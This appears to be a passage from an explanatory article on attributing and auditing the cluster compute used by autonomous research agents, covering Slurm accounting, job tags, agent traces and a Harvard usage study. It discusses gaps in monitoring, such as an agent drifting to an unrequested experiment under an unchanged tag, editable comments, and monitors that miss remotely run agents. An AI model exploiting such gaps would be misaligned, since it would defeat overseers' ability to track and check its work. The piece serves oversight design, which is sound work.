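# Attributing and auditing the compute used by autonomous research agents

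## How a research agent uses compute and what gets recorded

An autonomous research agent is a language model that repeatedly plans, calls software tools, starts experiments and acts on the results, with little human involvement between steps. Many of those experiments run on shared computer clusters. Cluster processors are expensive and in demand, so the organisations that own them record who used how much. When an agent picks its own experiments, often nobody watches it work, and these records are then the main evidence of what it did. Attribution means assigning a quantity of compute (broadly, processor time) to a person, an agent, a project or a purpose. Auditing means checking that assignment against other evidence.

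A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the harness as the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, orchestrating tool calls and returning results. A tool call is one action a model requests, such as running a command, editing a file or submitting work to a cluster. The harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then requests the next action.

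*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout of a research cluster. People log in to a few shared machines, the login nodes, to edit code and prepare data. Sustained computation should run on the compute nodes, which users access through a scheduler, a program such as Slurm that queues requests, assigns hardware to them and records what it assigned. Each request, called a job, must specify in advance how many processors, how much memory and how much time the work needs. Machine-learning jobs mostly use graphics processors (GPUs), and their use is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour. Agents use the same command line, files and scheduler as people do.

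### One request, from goal to hardware

Suppose a researcher, Ana, asks an agent to make a small image classifier more accurate without making it larger. The workflow in this example is close to a real one that Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) set up for a single agent on a Slurm cluster, described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*.

Ana begins by writing an instruction. Safdar and Saadeldin's instruction was a research brief containing the scientific question, design constraints, compute budget and possible directions, and a second document set out the procedure for each experiment. Ana's shorter brief gives the question, the dataset, a limit on the classifier's size and a budget of 500 GPU-hours. It is the only record in the chain that a person writes. If she revises it halfway through, she needs to keep the old version, as Safdar and Saadeldin did,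 or nobody will be able to tell which instruction applied when a given job ran.

The agent reads the code and the earlier results, then chooses a research direction, meaning the question or hypothesis that a group of experiments serves. It decides to test whether blurring some of the training images at random makes the classifier more robust. Ana did not ask for this test. The choice appears in the trace, the time-ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. The harness records the trace, but the model wrote much of the text in it.

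Settings determine how much of the trace is kept and where. OpenTelemetry, a project that publishes common formats for monitoring software, has a draft format for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's identifier, the conversation and the operation performed, but makes the text of messages opt-in. Claude Code, a harness for programming work, has a similar policy. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, an administrator must switch on the export of activity data to a central system. The exported data include session identifiers, token counts, costs and the number of code commits. For each tool call, they show which tool ran, for how long and whether it succeeded. They leave out the text of Ana's prompt and the full shell command unless the administrator enables those as well. A fuller transcript is stored in the user's own directory.

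Next the agent designs the experiment. It changes the training program and prepares four runs that differ only in the strength of the blur. The agent can write two records of this work, a code commit (a saved snapshot of the program with a short message) and an entry in an experiment log. Safdar and Saadeldin required their agent to write a log entry before every submission, giving the motivation, the prior work it drew on, the exact change and the expected budget. After the run, the agent added the result and a verdict. It committed a change only if it beat the best result so far and reverted it otherwise, so the log entry is what remains of a failed change. Together, such records make up a result's provenance, meaning the code, data, settings and run that produced it.

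The agent then calls a tool to submit the job. Some sites add a check at this point. *AI Coding Agents*, from the University of Southern California's computing centre (USC CARC), describes a small program that runs before the shell and file actions an agent proposes. The program blocks the action, asks the user or allows it, and writes each decision to an audit log. Before a job is submitted, the user is shown the script and prompted, so Ana could read the resource request. How much she could learn about the experiment would depend on what the script contains.

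Once the job is in the queue, Slurm opens an entry of its own. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that displays these entries, lists more than a hundred fields. SchedMD is the company behind Slurm. A few of the fields, filled in for Ana's job:

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| User | ana | the login under which the command ran |
| Account | vision-lab | the project account for the job |
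| JobName | sweep_07 | free text from the submitter |
| SubmitLine | sbatch run.sh | the command as issued |
| WorkDir | /home/ana/classifier | the directory the job ran in |
| Start, End | 15:10, 21:10 | the scheduler's clock |
| Elapsed | 06:00:00 | the scheduler's clock |
| AllocTRES | 4 GPUs, 32 CPUs, 256 GB | the scheduler's own assignment |
| Comment | (empty) | free text, if the site keeps it |

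By default, Slurm tracks processors, memory, nodes and energy, among other things, but not GPUs. SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* explains that a site has to add GPUs to the list, which also adds GPU memory and GPU utilisation.

The job starts at 15:10 and runs the training program as a set of processes (running programs) on four GPUs. This adds two more kinds of record. Meters on the hardware report utilisation, memory and energy, and the training program sends its progress to an experiment tracker. In Safdar and Saadeldin's case, every job logged its training loss, validation accuracy and some system statistics to the tracker. The agent can change what the tracker receives by editing the training program, but it has no such control over the meters. The meters still have limits. For example, Slurm's energy figure reflects a job's real consumption only when the job has exclusive use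 of its allocation.

These records are not linked automatically. Claude Code does not pass its monitoring settings to the programs it starts, so a training program would not report to the same collector unless someone configured it to. The only link between the trace and the scheduler entry may be a job number that Slurm printed and the harness happened to save.

### Inference and launched jobs

Ana's agent uses compute for inference and for the jobs it launches. Inference is the computation that runs the model each time it produces a message or requests a tool call.

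On the USC clusters, the command-line tool runs on the cluster under the user's account, while the model runs in the provider's cloud and receives the prompt, relevant file contents, command output, and error messages it needs at each step. The cluster's scheduler therefore does not record the GPUs that ran the model, and the provider does not measure use of the GPUs that trained the classifier.

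Inference is also measured in a different unit, in practice the token, which is a fragment of text about as long as a short word. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treats each call to a model as a separate item in the trace, and the agent format has fields for input and output tokens. Converting tokens into GPU-hours requires knowing what hardware served the model and how many other requests it was handling at the time. A customer usually does not know this, but an organisation that runs its own models could work it out. Safdar and Saadeldin could add up the GPU-hours of their jobs, but they had only an estimate of tokens from the budget because they had not logged token use systematically.

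An agent's token use and the compute used by its jobs need not rise and fall together. Safdar and Saadeldin told their agent to end its turn as soon as it had submitted a job, and a small script woke it when the job finished. The agent used no tokens while the job queued and trained. Ana's agent works the same way, so it does no inference during its six hours on four GPUs. On another day it might spend hours reading papers and rewriting code without launching a job, and an auditor who had only the scheduler's entries would think it had been idle.

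Both meters miss some work, such as a quick test that the agent runs directly on a login node, which uses the cluster's processors without going through the scheduler. USC's check blocks heavy computation there but lets a plain Python script run once the user confirms. Such a test uses little compute, but it may still mark the point where the agent changed direction.

### Four questions in one

It helps to split the question "What did the agent work on?" into four: who started the work, how much compute it used, what the work was for, and whether the record is complete and accurate.

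The user field in the table contains Ana's login. Ana is the principal, the identity that the system recognises, grants permissions to and names in its records. But the entry would look the same if she had typed the command herself. On the Harvard cluster where Zheng and colleagues worked, agents and humans share accounts, so telling them apart takes further evidence, such as a process's ancestry (which program started which). Even when the agent is identified, it is unclear who started the work, because Ana set the goal and the agent chose the experiment.

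Ana's agent had four GPUs for six hours, or 24 GPU-hours. The scheduler assigned the GPUs and timed the job, so the figure doesn't depend on anything Ana or the agent wrote. It counts all the time the GPUs were reserved, including any time they were idle. In one of Boston University's shared pools, researchers reserved 49,437 GPU-hours from July to September 2026 and utilised 26,601, or 54% (Boston University, 2026). Ana's GPUs may also have been idle for part of the six hours, though nobody else could use them during that time.

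The Slurm entry shows how much compute the job used, but not which experiment it ran. The agent could have drifted from Ana's goal that afternoon and tested whether one network can learn to predict another network's mistakes. If it had edited the training program to do this, kept the script's name, and submitted the job from the same directory with the same request, Slurm would have written an identical entry, and the total would again have been 24 GPU-hours. The hardware meters might have looked much alike too, since both experiments train small networks on the same images.

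A site could also require each job to carry a tag stating its project or purpose, or turn on Slurm's option to store the job's comment field, which remains editable afterwards. In this case the agent submits the job, so it writes both the tag and the comment. Slurm can optionally store the job's script too, but Ana's script consists mainly of a line that starts the training program, and the agent may have rewritten that program since.

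An experiment's purpose can also be described at more than one level. The label "classifier accuracy" would be correct for the blur experiment and for a dozen others that Ana might have considered a waste of her budget, because it identifies the project but not the research direction. To find the direction, someone has to go back through the log, the commit and then the trace, and at each step more of the evidence is the agent's own account of itself.

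A record can be incomplete even if every line in it is accurate, for example because nobody switched on the export or because a test ran on a login node. A complete record can also be wrong. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent that books flights may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, if an agent logs that it tested four strengths of blur, someone would have to check for four runs with those settings. If the runs are missing, the agent was not necessarily being deceptive, since it may have misread its own configuration file.

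Reconciliation, the standard test for completeness, compares the compute attributed in the records with an independent measure of the total. Suppose Ana's group keeps a compute ledger, a table meant to account for all the compute it used, with one workload per row. If the rows add up to 400 GPU-hours and the cluster's own figure is 460, then 60 GPU-hours are missing from the table. If both totals are 460, every hour has a row, but any row could still have the wrong description.

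People who work on this problem disagree about which of these questions the records should be able to settle. Some think an agent's compute should be recorded under the account of the person who started it, who is then responsible for it, and this is the view closest to existing cluster practice. Others want agents to have their own identity in the records, so that their actions can be told apart from their users'. A more ambitious proposal is to classify all of an organisation's compute by purpose and have auditors check the result. Some doubt that anyone can reliably reconstruct what an agent did from such records, however many there are.

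## The view that an agent's compute should be charged to its user

Research clusters already charge every job to a person's login and a project account. The most conservative view is that this is enough for agents too. The user decided to run the agent, set its goal and budget, and let it use their login, so its jobs count as theirs. If the agent wastes 100 GPU-hours, the user's group has 100 fewer to use, and if it disrupts the cluster, the staff know whom to contact.

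An agent can't pay an invoice, and cutting its allocation doesn't penalize it, so a person or group has to bear the cost whatever name appears in the record. Whoever bears the cost is usually also best placed to control it, since they can rewrite the agent's brief or stop the agent. Charging the user also means the cluster's operators don't have to decide whether a job is the agent's or the user's, which they would often get wrong. If the agent writes a job script and Ana, its user, changes two lines and submits it herself, it's hard to say whose job it is, but she is charged the same amount either way.

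The user's name can also link the cluster's records to the model provider's. If both keep totals per user, Ana's group can put the cost of her training jobs and her agent's inference on one bill.

### How Slurm charges a job

SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains that Slurm keeps accounting records by association, a combination of a cluster, an account, a user and optionally a partition (a group of nodes with its own rules). An administrator defines the cluster first, then the accounts, then the users who may charge work to them. Accounts can form a tree, so engineering might contain computer-science, which contains vision-lab. A user can belong to several accounts, and Slurm charges the user's default account when a job names none.

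Slurm checks these associations only if the site turns on enforcement. It then aborts any job that Ana's agent tries to charge to an account she can't use. The site can also put a limit on an association. Suppose Ana's limit is 500 GPU-hours, her agent has used 460, and it submits a job that needs 48. Under ordinary limit enforcement, Slurm can start the job and kill it when it reaches the limit. Under the stricter "safe" option, Slurm does not start the job, because it could not finish within the remaining 40 GPU-hours. Both settings cap the compute a runaway agent can use, even if nobody knows an agent is involved.

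The accounting system treats each login as belonging to a person. It identifies users by name rather than by numeric ID, and SchedMD tells sites that each user name should refer to the same person on every machine.

When a job ends, its entry refers to the association it was charged to and gives its final state, such as completed or failed. The entry has a ready-made field for CPU time but none for GPU time, so someone has to calculate it:

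GPU-hours = GPUs allocated × elapsed seconds ÷ 3,600

A job that holds 8 GPUs for 6 hours therefore costs 8 × 21,600 ÷ 3,600 = 48 GPU-hours.

Restarts can make this sum too low. If Slurm requeues a job, for example after a hardware failure, the database may hold more than one record under the same job number. According to SchedMD's manual, the query command, sacct, shows only the latest record unless the user asks for duplicates. Suppose Ana's agent runs a job on 8 GPUs for four hours, a node fails, and the job restarts and runs for six hours. The job has occupied 80 GPU-hours, but the default listing would include only the 48 from the second run.

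Slurm totals usage in the background by hour, day and month, so administrators rarely add up jobs one at a time. The sreport command turns these totals into reports. According to its manual page, SchedMD's *sreport*, an administrator can list usage by account, by user within each account, or for the heaviest users on the cluster. The account report shows a sum at each level, so the head of engineering can see the total for vision-lab and the lab can see Ana's share. The command reports CPU-minutes by default. An administrator who asks for GPUs instead would see Ana's 48 GPU-hours as 2,880 GPU-minutes. NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, gives its cluster users ready-made commands that list core-hours and job counts per user and per project.

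These totals don't always equal the sum of the time used by jobs. A site can reserve nodes for particular users or accounts, and Slurm divides any unused reserved time evenly among those who had access. Ana's total could then include hours in which neither she nor her agent ran anything. Anyone who reconciles a compute ledger against these reports may look for jobs that never existed unless they allow for this unused time.

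### Tagging jobs by project

Accounts usually correspond to teams, and a team may have a dozen projects. AWS Labs' *Job Tagging Strategy (Project-ID)*, a guide to tracking costs on Slurm clusters in Amazon's cloud, describes how to tag each job with its project. The person or program submitting the job writes the tag in the job's comment field, for example "project-id:llm-v2.1-pretrain". The recommended format gives the product, its version and the stage of work, so "llm-v2.1-sft" and "llm-v2.1-eval" would be later stages of the same model. After the jobs run, an administrator uses sacct to extract the comments from the accounting database, and Athena, Amazon's service for querying stored data, separates out the identifiers so that costs can be summed by project.

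Suppose Ana's agent tags three jobs in this way:

| Job | Account | Comment | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | vision-lab | project-id:classifier-v2-train | 48 |
| 4102 | vision-lab | project-id:classifier-v2-eval | 6 |
| 4103 | vision-lab | project-id:clasifier-v2-train | 24 |

The account total of 78 GPU-hours is correct, but the project total for "classifier-v2" is only 54 because the third job's tag is misspelled and the job is counted as a separate project. Slurm does not validate the comment, so AWS Labs supplies a small script for submitting jobs. The script stops if the account or project identifier is missing. Otherwise it writes the tag in the standard form with the submission time, but it doesn't check the spelling. A user or an agent can also bypass the script by calling Slurm's own submission command directly, with any comment or none.

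A site that wants to make tags compulsory can put the check inside Slurm. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* describes a plugin that Slurm's central controller runs on every submission, whichever command the submitter used. The plugin can log or change the request's parameters, or reject the job. A site could use it to refuse jobs without a project tag, or to compare each tag with a list of approved projects. *Job Submission Lua Plugin*, documentation from the GPU rental company TensorWave, describes using such a plugin to ensure that jobs have comments for resource tracking.

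The check has to be fast. The controller holds internal locks while this kind of script runs, and only one copy can run at a time, so a slow check would delay the whole cluster. Comparing a tag with a list is practical, but reading the training program to see whether it matches the tag would probably take too long, and the program could change before the job starts.

A submitter can change a job's comment while the job is waiting or running, and the plugin has a second function for checking such changes. Records in the accounting database can also be edited, using the command sacctmgr. The manual page for sacctmgr, as published by Arch Linux, lists a job's comment and recorded resources among the fields it can modify. A site that relies on tags for an audit should know who has permission to use that command.

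Slurm's workload characterization key, or wckey, is a better-controlled label than the comment. It groups jobs across accounts, so two labs working on one project could share a key. Slurm can stop users from running jobs under a key they don't have access to, and it can report usage by key without parsing text. Slurm would have rejected Ana's misspelt tag at submission if it had been a key. A site could also store its own label in one of two comment fields that ordinary users cannot edit, one for administrators and one that plugins typically fill in.

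Even strict validation, which catches typing errors and invented projects, relies on the submitter to choose the tag for the right project. Suppose the approved list includes "classifier-v2-train". If Ana's agent drifts to the experiment on predicting another network's mistakes and keeps the old tag, the plugin will accept the job, because it checks only that the tag exists and that Ana may use it.

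### Reserved hours and used hours

The 48 GPU-hours in the earlier example are reserved hours. If the eight GPUs averaged 50% utilisation over the six hours, actual use was 24 GPU-hours.

Slurm's terminology makes the two easy to confuse. Its reports have a column called "Used", but SchedMD explains that Slurm fills it from the resources allocated to each job, so it would show the full 48 hours. These totals don't include measured GPU utilisation. An administrator who requests that measurement in a usage report gets a zero, even if sacct has a real value for the same job, and could easily conclude that the GPUs had done nothing.

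Reserved hours are a good basis for billing because the cluster's owner paid for the eight GPUs whether or not Ana's program kept them busy. A bill based on use would charge Ana for less GPU time than an inefficient program kept from everyone else, and would give an agent no reason to release GPUs it had stopped using. SchedMD lets sites adjust the price by setting a billing weight for each type of resource in each partition, so an hour on a newer GPU can cost more than an hour on an older one.

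An audit may need both reserved and used hours. To check whether the records cover the whole cluster, an auditor should add up the reserved hours and compare them with the time Slurm classifies as allocated, which it separates from categories such as idle and down. Adding up used hours instead would leave 24 hours of Ana's job unexplained, even though nobody had hidden anything.

Used hours are more helpful for checking what a job did. An average of 50% could mean that all eight GPUs were half busy throughout, that four worked and four sat idle, or that the program crashed after three hours and held on to its GPUs. If the agent's log describes eight training runs side by side, four idle GPUs would contradict it. The auditor would need readings for each GPU over time to distinguish these cases. The word "used" is also slightly misleading, because GPU utilisation commonly measures the share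 of time the GPU was running something. A GPU can be busy by that measure and still be doing far less arithmetic than it could.

Billing systems may also divide reserved hours by whose capacity they came from. Amazon Web Services' *Usage reporting for cost attribution in SageMaker HyperPod* covers clusters that schedule work with Kubernetes instead of Slurm. In its example, an administrator reviews 180 days of usage on a cluster shared by 20 teams. Team A has used 200 GPU-hours, 170 from its own quota and 30 borrowed from idle capacity in the shared pool, and the administrator invoices it on that basis. If the finance department questions the invoice, the administrator can export a report on individual tasks and compare timestamps, machine types and interrupted jobs.

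That procedure would probably resolve a dispute over money. The reports also cover work started outside the quota system, which closes an obvious gap. But the split between 170 and 30 is about who owns the capacity, and an auditor could confirm both numbers without learning what Team A had trained.

### PegasusAI Studio

Charging an agent's compute to its user takes some engineering, because an agent can easily end up running under a shared service account, where its jobs are no longer linked to any one person. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this. Studio is a web-based workspace where scientists and coding agents build and run workflows, which are sets of jobs that depend on one another. It uses two established programs, Pegasus to plan the workflows and HTCondor to schedule the jobs.

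A user signs in with their home institution's credentials. The platform then starts a separate environment for that user and creates a new scheduler credential in their name. Every process in the environment, including every agent, runs under the user's identity with that credential, so the scheduler and the audit trail attribute an agent's jobs to the user. The agent has no privileges that the user lacks. If the user leases nodes on another cluster where they have an allocation, only that user's jobs can run on them, so an agent's work there is also charged to the right allocation.

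Studio backs up this identity by requiring approval for some actions. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but it has to ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, where changing a configuration file might alter the agent's own permissions. It also has to ask before every workflow submission. The user has therefore at least agreed to each submission, which makes it fairer to hold them responsible, but one approval can cover a lot of work. In a reanalysis of gravitational-wave data, a single launch produced 350 jobs.

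In one case study, a user was reconstructing images of the black hole M87, and the first two runs failed because three of the four software packages they needed had not been built properly. The agent read the failure reports, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. The third run completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed two prompts. Every job carried the user's scheduler identity, so the scheduler's record of two failures and a success would have looked the same if the user had spent the hour debugging alone.

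Studio also always keeps usage metrics for each user, including tokens, the duration of tool calls and the model used, and a dashboard shows which agent role handled each message. It stores the text of prompts and the arguments of tool calls, including shell commands, only if the user opts in, and it assumes a refusal if it can't read the setting. This is a reasonable way to protect privacy, but the facility, which can always find out who pays, may have much less evidence of what the agent was doing.

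Most of the evidence for Studio comes from people involved with it. Thareja and colleagues chose the case studies themselves, and they report that its main users so far have been its developers and collaborators who already knew Pegasus. The version for ordinary Slurm clusters has run on a three-node test cluster with three test users, but not yet at a production site. The case studies show that agents' jobs can carry the user's identity from start to finish without changes to the scheduler, but they did not test whether an outsider could tell from the records what an agent had done.

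### Rules at Harvard and Purdue

Universities can adopt the same position without new software by writing it into their rules. FASRC, the research computing group of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, tells account holders that they are responsible for their agents' actions, including any restricted data an agent leaks and any files it destroys, because the agents' processes run with the account holders' privileges. Account holders also have to monitor their agents' use of the cluster and paid model services, along with the costs.

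*Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, a page from Purdue University's research computing centre (RCAC), holds users accountable for everything an agent does under their account, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". It calls for more care because an agent can issue commands faster than a person can read them.

The two sets of rules differ in what they ask users to do:

| | Harvard | Purdue |
|---|---|---|
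| Limiting access | no elevated privileges; a sandbox or container where possible | no credentials in prompts; no sensitive data in world-readable locations |
| Supervision | watch sessions actively; no multiple agents without monitoring | confirm destructive or irreversible actions |
| Shared login nodes | limit the number of agents | keep agent activity light |
| Submitting work | follow the cluster's general rules | use Slurm for all nontrivial work, with a time limit and the correct account |
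| Disruptive agents | users should stop them; staff may introduce automatic controls | staff may stop them without notice |

Purdue's requirement to use Slurm matters most for the records. An agent that follows it leaves a scheduler entry for every substantial computation, charged to the correct account, and the time limit stops any job the agent has lost track of. RCAC also says it routinely logs the software users load, the applications they run, hardware readings and the contents of batch scripts, which is considerably more than billing requires. Harvard's rules do more to cover inference. They prohibit using personal accounts and personal API keys (credentials that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner) for work on the cluster, so the cost of an agent's tokens should not go on a private credit card that the university can't see.

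Neither page includes an instruction for users to mark the jobs that an agent submitted. This is consistent with the view behind the rules, since a user who answers for everything done under the account doesn't reduce their liability by identifying the agent's jobs.

### Telling the user and the agents apart

Suppose that on one day Ana submits a job that uses 16 GPU-hours, the agent working on her classifier submits one that uses 48, and a second agent that she asked to clean up a dataset submits one that uses 24. Slurm charges her for 88 GPU-hours. That total is correct, and it is all her group's finance office needs. But the head of the lab can't tell from the user field how much of it the agents used, or which of them exceeded its budget, because the field contains "ana" for all three jobs.

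Studio's scheduler records would have the same problem. Its five interchangeable coding agents all run under the user's identity, much as agents and people share accounts on the Harvard cluster that Zheng and colleagues studied.

Ana's lab could try to solve this within ordinary accounting. An administrator could create an account called vision-lab-agents under vision-lab and give Ana permission to use it, and Ana could tell both agents to charge their jobs there. Slurm's reports would then show a subtotal for agents. Giving each agent its own wckey would also separate their usage. This takes almost no effort and is probably worth doing.

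The agents still have Ana's login, so they can charge any account she belongs to. If an agent leaves out the account option, Slurm will charge the job to her default account, vision-lab, and count it as her own work. Such omissions would make the agents' share look smaller than it was. The submission plugin could not correct the mistake from the login alone, because it receives Ana's user ID whether she or an agent submits the job.

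A defender of the view could reply that Ana is responsible for the 88 GPU-hours, so she should keep whatever notes she needs to explain them, and the cluster has no reason to track her agents. That seems right for a researcher with one agent and a modest budget. It's less convincing if she leaves twenty agents running overnight, or if one of them starts others that she never configured. She would still be responsible, because the login is hers, but she might know no more than the auditor about which agent submitted which job.

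The view also helps little when the question is more about the agent's conduct than about money. If someone used Ana's login to copy a restricted dataset, Harvard's rules would hold her responsible for her agent's part in it, but investigators would also want to know whether she copied it herself, told an agent to copy it, or had an agent that did so unprompted. The answer could affect whether they disciplined Ana, for example, or withdrew the agent from every other user. Investigators could get that answer from the access records alone only if the cluster gave each agent a credential that Ana did not use for her own work.

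## The view that agents need their own identity in the records

Zheng and colleagues want every cluster to separate agents from their users in this way. They argue that a computing facility should treat agents as principals in their own right, with interfaces and policies designed for how agents work, and that agents should take account of site rules and the cost of shared resources. They reject banning agents because research would lose their benefits and staff would struggle to enforce a ban, since agents use the same shell, files and scheduler as people. They also reject treating agents as ordinary users because they expect the extra load and security risks to grow as more people adopt agents.

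Zheng and colleagues conclude that neither the process nor the account is the right unit for a cluster to count. Suppose Ana's two agents are searching through thousands of files and slowing the shared storage for everyone. Staff could limit the requests each process may send, but every tool call runs in a new process, so each call would start with a fresh allowance. If they limited Ana's account instead, they would slow her own work along with both agents. Staff would need a unit in between, such as one agent or one of its sessions, but ordinary cluster accounting doesn't record either.

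### How the Harvard study told agents from people

Zheng and colleagues measured activity on Harvard's FASRC cluster, which has more than 1,740 compute nodes and 2,000 GPUs, to find out how much agents already do. From 7 July to 1 August 2026, the cluster received 7,088,836 jobs from 1,611 users, who used 35.7 million CPU-hours and 724,120 GPU-hours. Agents and people shared accounts, so the researchers had to infer which activity came from agents.

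Across the cluster, collectors regularly recorded Slurm's jobs, the nodes assigned to them and GPU utilisation. On the login nodes, a program took a full snapshot every five minutes, and a lighter monitor read the list of running processes five times a second. The monitor mainly tracked processes started from a terminal or belonging to a known agent harness. The researchers used its readings to reconstruct the sequence of commands in each session.

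They then labelled each login-node process by its ancestry. On Linux, every process has a parent, the process that started it. Suppose Ana opens a terminal and starts Claude Code, which opens a shell and submits a job with the sbatch command. The ancestors of sbatch include the agent's shell, Claude Code and the shell in Ana's terminal. Claude Code is a recognised harness, so the rule labels sbatch as agent-driven. If Ana types sbatch herself, its ancestors include her interactive shell but no harness, so the rule labels it human-driven. The researchers excluded any process with neither a harness nor an interactive shell among its ancestors.

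The method needs no cooperation from users, and an agent can't avoid the label by changing its job name or comment. It misses some activity, including many very short commands. A process that lasts a twentieth of a second has only about a one in four chance of being recorded. Zheng and colleagues think this should not bias their results, because it resembles taking samples over time. That would be true if agents' and people's commands lasted about equally long, but agents' commands were probably shorter. Relative to the jobs they submitted, agents ran the quick file-reading command head 40 times as often as people did and the text-editing command sed 98 times as often. People more often opened an interactive editor, which can stay open for an hour. The monitor may therefore have missed a larger share of the agents' commands. If so, the real gap in command rates is wider than the measured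 one.

Unrecognised harnesses cause a different error. If Ana wrote her own harness and started it from her terminal, the rule would label its commands human-driven, because they would descend from an interactive shell and not from any harness on the researchers' list. This would make agents look rarer and people look faster than they are.

An agent can also use a cluster without running on it. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes a system that ran the agent on a researcher's laptop in all four reported cases. The researcher logged in once, and the agent then sent its commands over the same connection without an interactive login. A monitor on the cluster would find no harness among these commands' ancestor processes, and probably no interactive shell, so the Harvard rule would exclude them. Slurm would still record the jobs under the researcher's name. A monitor that watches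 only the login nodes would also miss an agent running inside a job on a compute node.

### Agents' share of the cluster

The main result is that 19.5% of users accounted for 55.8% of all job submissions. The same users accounted for 42.7% of GPU-hours and 29.1% of CPU core-hours. If these percentages apply to the cluster's full totals, about 314 people accounted for some 309,000 GPU-hours, roughly three times as many per person as everyone else.

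Multiplying the 55.8% by the seven million jobs could give a meaningless number, because Zheng and colleagues count submissions and jobs differently. A job array is a single submission that starts many similar tasks. They count the array as one submission but count each of its tasks as a job.

They also compared how agents and people worked:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
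| Time to resubmit after inspecting and editing (median) | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Job duration (median) | 193 seconds | 278 seconds |
| Jobs that finished within a minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Jobs sent to the test partition | 1.07% | 0.29% |
| Scheduler queries per submitted job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| Memory request left unchanged after running out of memory | 3% | 40% |

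Agents issued commands at 20.8 times the human rate but resubmitted jobs only about 1.9 times as fast, probably because much of each cycle is spent waiting for jobs. Most of the extra commands were small steps between jobs, such as reading part of a file or installing a package. Agents completed 91.3% of their cycles within three hours, compared with 88.8% for people, so the difference in speed came mainly from short trials.

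Some of these differences may reflect who uses agents. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups are different populations. A researcher who already ran many short trials might be quicker to adopt an agent, and the study didn't compare the same people before and after adopting one.

### Agents' jobs or agent users' jobs

The paper's abstract and introduction assign the headline shares to users who run coding agents, while its results section assigns them to the agents. These could be very different amounts. On the day when Ana submitted a job of 16 GPU-hours and her two agents submitted jobs of 48 and 24, a count by user would put all 88 GPU-hours in the agents' share, and a count by job would put 72 there.

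The count by user seems more likely. The 19.5% is a share of people, and the simplest way to get matching figures for jobs and GPU-hours is to add up everything those people ran. Zheng and colleagues also divide the population into agent users and human users when they discuss limitations. Their process labels come from the login nodes while their totals come from Slurm, and they don't explain how they linked a job to the process that submitted it.

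Some evidence supports the other reading. The paper compares cancellations and run times for "agent-submitted" and "human-submitted" jobs, which suggests that each job had a label. The researchers could have produced the labels by matching each sbatch command that the monitor saw to a job with the same user and submission time. They could also have given every job the label of its user, and it's unclear from the paper which they did.

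If they counted by user, 42.7% is an upper limit on the share of GPU-hours launched by the agents they recognised. A biologist who asked Claude Code to fix one plotting script, then submitted 5,000 GPU-hours of simulations by hand, would add all 5,000 to the total, so the agents' own share could be far smaller. Any agents that the rule missed would raise that share by an unknown amount. The figure is enough for a manager who wants to know whether heavy users have taken up agents, but measuring how much compute ran on experiments that no person had submitted would require a count by job.

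The ambiguity is a good argument for the paper's proposal. The researchers had data from the whole cluster and a purpose-built monitor, but their paper leaves open how much compute the agents launched. If every job had carried an agent identifier, they could have calculated either total by simple addition.

### Logins and identifiers

Zheng and colleagues don't specify what form an agent's identity should take. It could be a credential, which a system checks before allowing an action, or an identifier, which software only writes into the record.

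The credential could be a second login. Ana's lab might request one called ana-agent, which would belong to the vision-lab account but have its own entry in Slurm. Jobs submitted under it would appear separately even if the agent left out every tag. Staff could also limit how many jobs ana-agent may have waiting or running. SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the official manual for Slurm's account-management command, describes such a limit. It would restrain an agent that kept resubmitting a broken script, while Ana could keep working normally.

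Someone would have to create these logins, give them access to the right files and remove them later. The logins also fit awkwardly with Slurm's design, which assumes that a username refers to a person. The arrangement would fail if the agent could read Ana's credentials and submit jobs as her.

A login is also too coarse to describe everything an agent does. Zheng and colleagues found that agent processes on the login nodes had a median age of 7.5 days, long enough to work on several unrelated questions. An agent can also start sub-agents, which each take on part of a task and may last only a few minutes. Creating a login for each would be impractical, so an auditor also needs identifiers inside the trace.

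According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code already records a session identifier, a prompt identifier shared by all the events that follow one prompt, and an identifier for each tool call. With tracing on, it arranges events in a tree of spans, each of which records one timed operation. Each prompt starts a new branch containing the model requests and tool calls it leads to. When the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's requests and tool calls go under the tool call that started it, so an auditor can follow the whole chain of delegation in one trace.

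According to Last9's *Claude Code*, a guide from a monitoring company, a sub-agent's model requests include its own identifier and, unless the main agent started it directly, its parent's identifier. An auditor who relied on the parent field alone might think a sub-agent started by the main agent had no parent, and would need the tree to see where it came from.

Other agent programs keep similar traces. AAIF's *Agent observability* reports that OpenHands, Goose and OpenClaw can export their model and tool calls in OpenTelemetry's format, while Hermes relies more on transcripts.

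The shared vocabulary is still changing. OpenTelemetry has fields for an agent's identifier and version, which would help an auditor tell whether two runs used the same build, but the project has moved them to a separate collection of conventions for generative AI. Greptime's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41 and says the conventions were still in development in May 2026. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* gives the same status for the new collection. A cluster that keeps traces for years should therefore store the format version with them, or later queries may use the wrong field names.

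### Joining a trace to a job

The trace shows which agent acted, and the scheduler shows how much hardware the job received. Combining the two records requires a value that appears in both.

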